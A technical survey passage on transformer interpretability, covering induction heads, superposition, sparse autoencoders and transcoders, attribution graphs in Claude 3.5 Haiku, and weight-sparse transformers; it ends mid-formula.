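The rotation R cancels out of the product W_in W_out of a later layer's reading matrix and an earlier layer's writing matrix. This product shows how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues called such products virtual weights and preferred studying them to studying the stream itself, which they expected to be unusually hard to interpret. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 dense blocks have already written to the stream. Together they have 100 times as many hidden units as the stream has coordinates, so the units'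 outputs probably have to overlap.

### Coordinates that training favours

Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This suggests that the coordinates of trained models are not arbitrary, because a large feature in a random direction would spread over all D coordinates, with about 1/√D of its size in each.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these sometimes took extreme values. To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, they calculated the kurtosis of each vector's entries:

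κ = mean[(x − x̄)⁴] / (mean[(x − x̄)²])²

The entries of a vector with a random direction follow a bell curve, for which κ is 3. If 1,279 entries were either 1 or −1 and the last one were 20, κ would be about 73. The trained model's κ values were far above 3, and they fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same vectors.

They then tested possible causes. Normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer, treats coordinates separately to a small extent, but the outliers remained when they used a version without this property. With that version, they could rotate the trained model's matrices as described above, and its loss hardly changed. They also trained a model in which every layer read and wrote through its own fixed random rotation. It performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of its stream was close to 3. The original model therefore does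 have favoured coordinates, but a model can perform as well without them.

This left the training algorithm as the most likely cause. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), ordinary gradient descent changes the first weight three times as much as the second, while Adam's first step changes both about equally. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the axes used to store the weights. As *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains, if one rotates the weights, trains the network and undoes the rotation, gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

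The 2023 experiments did not prove that Adam was responsible, but *From Attention to Activation* provides stronger evidence. It presents an optimiser that transforms the gradients with orthogonal matrices, which include rotations. Combined with a change to the softmax, this optimiser lowered the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. These results do not show that the outlying coordinates have a meaning, because a coordinate can stand out because of the optimiser and still mix many features.

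### What a head attends to and what it copies

Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps in an attention head, so Elhage and colleagues simplified the head's description by multiplying its four matrices in pairs. Without the factor √d, the score is xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the output is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, with W_OV = W_O W_V. W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it copies from there.

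In a model with a single attention layer and no dense blocks, carrying both products through to the vocabulary gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token. One gives the score between any two tokens, and the other shows how attending to a token changes the prediction of every possible next token. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compared this kind of understanding to that of a large database, where people fully understand how it works but can't hold it all in mind.

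The tables also explain some odd errors. Suppose a head attends from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", which makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. The copying table depends only on "keep", so the head raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" after either word. It therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models.

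### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

Most heads in the one-layer model copied earlier tokens, but only to places where those tokens were plausible in general. A two-layer model can copy more precisely by using induction heads, which continue "A B … A" with "B" even if A and B never occurred together in training.

It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At every position, that head attends one step back and writes the token it finds there into the stream. The induction head then compares the current token with these records. For the text "Aunt Sally met Aunt", the comparison at the last word looks like this:

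| Token | Preceding token, as written by the previous-token head | Match with the query "Aunt" |
|---|---|---|
| Aunt | none | no |
| Sally | Aunt | yes |
| met | Sally | no |
| Aunt | met | no |

The induction head attends to "Sally" and copies it, so "Sally" becomes the likelier next word. In symbols, the stream at position j now contains xⱼ + P xⱼ₋₁, where P is the copying matrix of the previous-token head. The induction head's score is therefore

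xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + xᵢᵀ W_QK P xⱼ₋₁

and the second term is large when the token at i equals the token at j − 1. The researchers named this K-composition, because one head's output enters another's keys. Output can also enter the queries or the values of a later head.

They tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary statistics of language could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also supported the account, since both the matching and the copying matrices had the properties it requires. An error in their software had affected one diagram, however. The two-step mechanism still holds in the corrected version, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

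A transformer can learn induction heads during training, but they are not built into its architecture. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how they form in a modified transformer on a minimal task. The time an induction head took to emerge grew with the square of the context length, and only three dimensions of the space of possible weights accounted for its emergence.

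### Learning from context

Language models predict later tokens better than earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and proposed that induction heads account for most of it.

In models with at least two layers, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token's probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at the later position (e⁰·⁴ ≈ 1.5). Induction heads formed in the same interval, but something else that formed then, such as a general ability to combine layers, could be responsible for the rise.

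To intervene on the cause, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of the previous token into the current one:

kⱼ ← αkⱼ + (1 − α)kⱼ₋₁

with a learned α between 0 and 1. This makes the previous-token head unnecessary, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models, which had never shown the abrupt improvement, now did, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the learning from context. The researchers had no such ablations for their largest models. They graded the evidence themselves:

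| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with dense blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the answer also depends on what "learning from context" means. They tested 12 models on few-shot tasks, in which the prompt gives ten examples and the model must answer an eleventh case. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose average output on a task can restore correct answers when the prompt's examples have shuffled labels.

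Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy, but the two kinds are correlated, and some heads score fairly high on both measures. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, the harm was no greater than from removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage. On the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, the difference in loss, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew.

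So the 2022 claim holds for the quantity measured in small models, but not for few-shot learning in larger ones. Induction heads may still matter during training, because many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed later, while no heads changed in the other direction.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights, though easy to display, do not reliably show which words a prediction depends on. They trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying reviews. The weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance, and Jain and Wallace could often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

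Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that altering the attention weights for one input at a time proves little, because in a real network those weights result from training all the parts together. They trained entire networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights and partly succeeded, but the alternative weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler network. On some of the tasks, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so those tasks could not show whether attention explains predictions. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

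The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace's alternatives are evidence against attention as an explanation if the word means the unique cause of a prediction, but weaker evidence if it means one account that fits what the network learned.

The formula for a head shows how both sides could be right. Position j contributes Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, which depends on both the weight Aᵢⱼ and the vector W_OV xⱼ. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a contribution of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 gives one of length 0.5. If two positions have the same vector, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the head's output. This may well happen in recurrent networks, where neighbouring states contain much of the same information.

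Gradients are not a reliable standard either. The slope of an attention weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A), which is 0.25 when A is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when A is 0.99. A key can therefore have a small gradient and look unimportant because the head attends to it so strongly.

Transformers arrange attention heads in layers, which adds another complication. Elhage and colleagues concluded that attention patterns are straightforward to interpret when a head acts alone but can mislead when heads combine. In "Aunt Sally met Aunt", the induction head's pattern correctly shows "Sally" as the source of the prediction. It does not show that the first "Aunt" matters, although the head would not have attended to "Sally" without it.

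### Heads that take over after ablation

Ablation avoids some of these problems because it measures an effect on the output, but other heads may compensate for the missing one. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the correct token, and a later head adds 2.5, but only when the first is missing. Ablating the first head then lowers the score by only 0.5. Recording the later head's normal activity would not reveal it as a substitute because, unlike an ordinary duplicate, it does this work only after the ablation.

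In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". After they disabled the attention heads that copy "Mary" to the end, other heads did the copying instead.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, saw signs of the same effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. To stop it from completing a second "Aunt" with "Sally", they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Freezing removes one source of compensation, so comparing the two results gives a rough estimate of its size. But the frozen network no longer runs as it normally does. The experiment with freezing measures what a head contributes,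 while the one without freezing tests whether the normal network can manage without it.

### Why a head attends where it does

An attention pattern shows that a head connects two positions, but not which properties of the tokens made them match. Kamath and colleagues calculated this by writing the residual stream at each position as a sum of features from a sparse autoencoder, plus an error. If aₘ is the activity of feature fₘ at the query's position and bₙ that of feature gₙ at the key's position, then, apart from scaling, the score is

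Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W_QK gₙ) + terms for biases and errors

Suppose the feature "Mary" has an activity of 2 at the query, "token after Mary" has an activity of 3 at the key, and the head's matrices give this pair a value of 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads combined a general preference for names with a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" made the model predict generic names for aunts instead, which is causal evidence that the feature helps direct attention.

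The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers had not expected. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they clashed. The model did not seem to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" at the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

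A position's attention weight also depends on the other positions' scores, because the softmax normalizes all the scores together. With scores of 3, 0 and 0, the first position receives a weight of 0.91. With scores of 3, 3 and 0, it receives 0.49, although its own score has not changed. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find which other positions mattered.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space of queries and keys into small subspaces, each for one kind of match, such as belonging to the same semantic category. It also calculates how much of the attention score these matches leave unexplained.

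*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads across ordinary text as well as on chosen tasks. One induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It copied the line break as a literal induction head would, but its keys matched the sound at the end of the line, which is more abstract than matching an identical token.

Another head had three unrelated behaviours. It connected the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the parts of long words, and successive line breaks. It attended strongly to year tokens only for years from 1000 to 1986. This resembles the polysemantic units of InceptionV1, but a head can keep its behaviours separate by writing in many directions. A unit has a single output direction, so later layers need other units to tell its meanings apart. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found several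 subfunctions along separate directions inside heads that earlier work had given a single role.

The hardest head to interpret in *HeadVis* connected places that do not belong together. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". This connection could not be predicted from the two words alone, because an earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

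## Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing a dense network through a sparser substitute

Most of a transformer's weights are in its dense blocks, whose hidden units are hard to interpret because many of them are polysemantic. Researchers at Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small language model released in October 2024. They trained a separate network, with millions of rarely active units, to imitate the dense blocks, and then traced the connections between those units. They had reason to expect such a substitute to exist because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions.

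### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks small enough to analyse mathematically. Each network compresses n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the rectified linear function. Each entry of x is the strength of one feature. This strength is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The column Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

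With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how rare the features were. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

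Because these directions overlap, the features interfere with one another. The table shows this for five directions of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with every bias set to −0.31.

| Feature | Direction | Feature 1 active: before bias | Output | Features 1 and 3 active: before bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
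| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the outputs for features 2 and 5 also receive 0.31. The bias cancels this but lowers the output for feature 1 to 0.69, which the network could correct by making the direction vectors longer. When features 1 and 3 are active together, h is (0.19, 0.59), exactly in the direction of feature 2, so the output contains feature 2 instead of features 1 and 3.

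Such errors matter less when features are rare. If each of the five features is absent 90 per cent of the time, two or more occur together in about 8 per cent of cases. If each is absent 99 per cent of the time, that share falls to about 0.1 per cent.

The rectification is also essential. Without it, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls when the network stores another feature, and the second rises when directions overlap. In this linear version, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps. Rectification removes the errors from negative overlaps, and a negative bias removes the errors from small positive overlaps, so a feature that is active alone causes little error.

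Large networks have room for many more features than the pentagon, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, the researchers invented the features in these experiments and warned that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. They hypothesised that a real network approximately simulates a much larger, sparser one with a separate unit for each feature. If so, an investigator could try to recover the larger network.

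### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for the features in a layer's activity h without knowing them in advance. In a common version, it computes

a = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The vector a has one entry for each feature, many more than h has. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, and training keeps each column at length 1. The first part of the loss makes the reconstruction ĥ accurate, the second keeps most features inactive, and λ sets the balance between them.

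In the pentagon, an autoencoder can describe the activity (0.19, 0.59) as feature 2 with a strength of 0.62, or as features 1 and 3 with a strength of 1 each. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty adds 0.62λ to the loss for the first and 2λ for the second. The first therefore has the lower loss even when the second is true. This mistake is less likely when features are rare, but it can still happen.

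By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters, as Barez and colleagues recount. But a list of features does not show how the network computes one from another. An investigator can train one autoencoder on the activity before a dense block and another on the activity after it, but the earlier features still affect the later ones through the block's hidden units. A feature's effect on those units depends on which other features are active, so the connection between an earlier feature and a later one has no fixed strength.

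### Transcoders

A transcoder imitates the dense block itself. It receives the block's input x and learns to reproduce the block's output y, using features that are rarely active. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream. If feature s has an activity of aₛ, its direct contribution to the total input of a later feature t is

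aₛ (dₛ · eₜ)

The features' activation functions provide the nonlinearity that the block's hidden units provided before, so none of those uninterpreted units remain in between.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's block and every later one:

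a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σₖ≤ₗ W_dec(k→l) a(k)

JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The loss is

Σₗ ‖y(l) − ŷ(l)‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ)

where dᵢ joins all the decoder vectors of feature i and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts the active features.

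The cross-layer design suits a residual network, in which a feature can persist through many layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that separate transcoders tend to learn such a feature again at each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced this path with features in the first layer. However, the cross-layer substitute is larger. For a model with 17 dense blocks, it needs 17 × 18 / 2 = 153 decoder matrices instead of 17.

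### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features contribute to one prediction on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. Replace the dense blocks with the transcoder. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the block's real output and the imitation.
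3. Freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values.
4. Draw a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely next token. Calculate the link from s to t as aₛwₛₜ, where wₛₜ adds up all the direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
5. Remove the nodes and links that have little influence on the prediction.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand and label the groups.

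With the error terms, the substitute's output exactly matches the original model's on this prompt. Freezing makes every step between two features linear, so the links into a feature add up to its total input.

Pruning is necessary because the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. To measure influence, the researchers take the absolute values of the links, scale them so that those into each node add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The influence along paths of every length is then

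B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the prediction "Austin" gets 60 per cent of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 40 per cent from a "Texas" feature. If "say Austin" gets half of its own input from "Texas", the total influence of "Texas" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Pruning the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of all nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20 per cent.

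### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

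The graph contained both direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a longer route. On the longer route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group that promotes the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and this group together activated "say Austin" features.

Since the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested it by changing the same features in the original model:

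| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model's completion is no longer a capital |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

They had found the "California" features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

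The swap is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step. Damage alone might well stop the network from answering "Austin", but it would be unlikely to make the network name the capital of a particular state that the prompt never mentions. The swap doesn't show how much the two-step route and the shortcut each contributed to the original answer. The interventions were also stronger than an ordinary ablation, because the researchers set the inhibited features to a negative multiple of their usual activity.

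The procedure holds the altered activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. This makes changes in other features weaker evidence for the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues considered the effects on the model's actual output the most important test.

### Sums and rhymes

For the prompt "36+59=", one group of Haiku's features handled the last digit of the answer and another handled its approximate size. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. Other features promoted answers near 92, and together the two groups gave 95.

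The architecture explains why the model needs features for particular pairs of digits. Suppose a feature adds a contribution u from the first number and v from the second, and is active if the total, including its bias, is above zero. To detect every pair that adds up to 5, it must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

The same bias applies to each pair, so if both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not sum to 5. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore needs an intermediate step, which the features for pairs of digits provide. An investigator could have predicted from the form of the network alone that this step was needed, but not which features would provide it.

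When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a final 6, the model gave 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Inhibiting the features for a final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. The graph correctly indicated that the last digit would change but did not reliably predict the new digit.

The method can also find mechanisms that researchers did not expect. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. Changing these features affected the final word only when the researchers changed them at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

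### How much the substitute captures

Ameisen and colleagues also ran the substitute without error terms or frozen attention. For an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the result.

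The imitation of Haiku was less accurate than that of the smaller model, although it used more features:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

The error terms in an attribution graph represent the difference between the substitute and the original model. They have no incoming links, so researchers cannot trace what caused them. In one example, the researchers could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the prediction back to the input tokens, compared with 37 per cent when they used separate transcoders. In another, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the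 origin of the refusal.

Freezing the attention patterns also means that the graph does not show why the model attended to a particular word. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature at option B but did not show how the model had identified that option as correct. Kamath and colleagues' later analysis of queries and keys addresses this gap.

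The graphs also show only active features, although suppressing a feature can be just as important. In some contexts, Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, an investigator has to know that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they estimated that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

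### Why each graph covers a single prompt

The product dₛ · eₜ does not depend on the prompt, so in principle it could give a single map of all the connections between features. But superposition makes many of the connections in such a map misleading. Because millions of features share the residual stream, their vectors overlap, and two features that are never active together can still have a large product. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game had no clear relation to games.

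According to Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, avoiding these connections was the main reason for studying single prompts. An alternative is to adjust each connection by how often its two features are active together:

Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here Vᵢⱼ is the fixed connection from feature i to feature j, and E is an average over many texts. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero. Ameisen and colleagues found many more interpretable connections this way, but the measure handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the measure removes an important connection.

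### Different features from the same network

The choice of transcoder affects which features an investigator finds. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each relevant feature covered only some of the contexts. Larger transcoders tended to split features more finely. A specific feature can also cover cases that a general one would otherwise include, leaving, for example, a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

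*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model's activity does not break down into a unique set of sparse features. If several sets describe the activity about equally well, a good description is not enough to show that the model computes with the features in any particular set.

The features may still reflect a more stable structure. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which individual features varied between independently trained autoencoders but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. For example, two autoencoders might learn pairs of directions that differ by a 45-degree rotation but span the same plane.

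This supports claims about groups of features better than claims about single ones. The conclusion about Dallas does not require one unique "Texas" feature, because the researchers changed a whole group and observed its combined effect. Splitting one of those features in two would make little difference. But the researchers grouped the features by hand, and another investigator might divide them differently.

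### Similar outputs from different mechanisms

Even a substitute that matched the original model's results perfectly could calculate them differently. Barez and colleagues compare recent work on circuits in language models with the extraction of automata from recurrent networks in the 1990s. John Kolen objected to the earlier work on the grounds that the extracted structure might come from the observer's method. A similar objection applies here, because the transcoder's design favours certain explanations.

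The Copenhagen example shows how this can happen. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder's graph does not show this interaction. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder's graph is easier to read but less faithful.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by training on varied text and requiring the transcoder to match every dense block, not just the final output. They also compared the graphs' predictions with the results of interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model.

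A more demanding test applied the same disturbance to the original and to the substitute, with its error terms and frozen attention, and compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed the activity better but were slightly worse at matching the direction of these effects and much worse at matching their size. Accurate reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness, and a graph's long chains of steps deserve less confidence than its single links.

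Barez and colleagues list unstable features and the lack of a unique solution among the problems of sparse autoencoders, and the fidelity of substitutes among the field's open problems. They also say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the most serious safety problems. Researchers can avoid needing a substitute by training the model itself with few connections. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method for models with published weights. Other groups can test it on those models, but not on Haiku, whose weights Anthropic has not published.

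### A shared workspace in the residual stream

Attribution graphs follow one prediction at a time. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead looked for representations that serve many different tasks. They began with the directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer l, they averaged the effect of a small change in the residual stream on its final state:

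J(l) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)]

The average covers positions t, positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an intermediate state by J(l) and then applying the model's output layer gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Csordás and colleagues had applied the output layer directly, which is equivalent to replacing J(l) with the identity matrix.

The highest-scoring words often appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an instruction to count to five and introspect, these words included "halfway" and "done". The researchers use the term J-space for the set of states that a few of these word directions can describe. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still produced fluent text but struggled with more complex reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model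 can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which in one neuroscientific theory makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes in the brain. They do not claim that the model has the brain's recurrent connections or separate processors, and they take no position on whether it has experiences.

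The J-space serves as this workspace only in a band of intermediate layers, although the transformer's layers all have the same general plan and its residual stream has no section reserved for information that many tasks share. In AlexNet, two separate branches determined where specialisation could appear. Here the specialisation consists of directions within a stream that every layer uses, so a diagram of the network doesn't show where to find it.

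The workspace seems to be a useful category, but its boundaries are less certain. The method assigns directions only to single tokens, although many concepts need several tokens. There are more of these directions than dimensions, so the same state can be described in several ways, and the researchers had to choose how many directions to allow at once. They also found that these directions connect unusually widely with the weights of earlier and later layers. They chose the directions for their average effect on the output, which may explain some of the influence on later layers but would not explain the connections with earlier ones.

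*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is an outside commentary on the work. The two neuroscientists discussed the work with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while it was in progress, and the researchers revised their report partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions.

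## Weight-sparse transformers: removing connections so that the rest can be read

A transcoder makes a dense network easier to trace, but researchers then have to show that it works the same way as the part of the network it replaces. That step is unnecessary if the network itself has few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

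Weight sparsity should discourage superposition by favoring features that have their own coordinates in the residual stream. A unit needs only one nonzero weight to read such a feature, but it needs 500 to read a feature spread over 500 coordinates.

The limit on nonzero weights also fixes the coordinates of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary in an ordinary transformer. Most rotations of the stream would spread the few weights a unit uses to read from it over many coordinates and exceed the limit, so it makes sense to interpret the coordinates one at a time.

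### Training with few connections

After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two. They are 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0, and the next step changes them to 0.8, −0.3, 0.05 and −0.4. The procedure keeps 0.8 and −0.4, so the fourth connection replaces the second. Training starts with a dense network and gradually reduces the number of weights kept, usually over the first half of the run.

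The designers of a weight-sparse transformer choose only how many connections to keep, and training selects which ones, whereas LeCun chose which connections to leave out of his digit networks. A diagram drawn before training would look the same as that of a dense transformer, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out how it is wired.

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates, called channels. Gao and colleagues also limited activity, typically keeping only the largest quarter of the values at several points in each layer. A separate dense table records which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to learn this.

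### Searching for the smallest circuit

The researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations of a piece of code, such as a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still perform it. A node is one hidden unit, one entry of a head's query, key or value, or a layer's read from or write to one channel.

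The algorithm leaves the model's weights alone and learns a number τᵢ between −1 and 1 for every node. The node stays in the circuit if τᵢ is positive. Its activity aᵢ becomes

mᵢaᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)āᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 for a node in the circuit and 0 for any other, and āᵢ is the node's average activity on ordinary training text. The search minimises

task loss + λ Σ mᵢ

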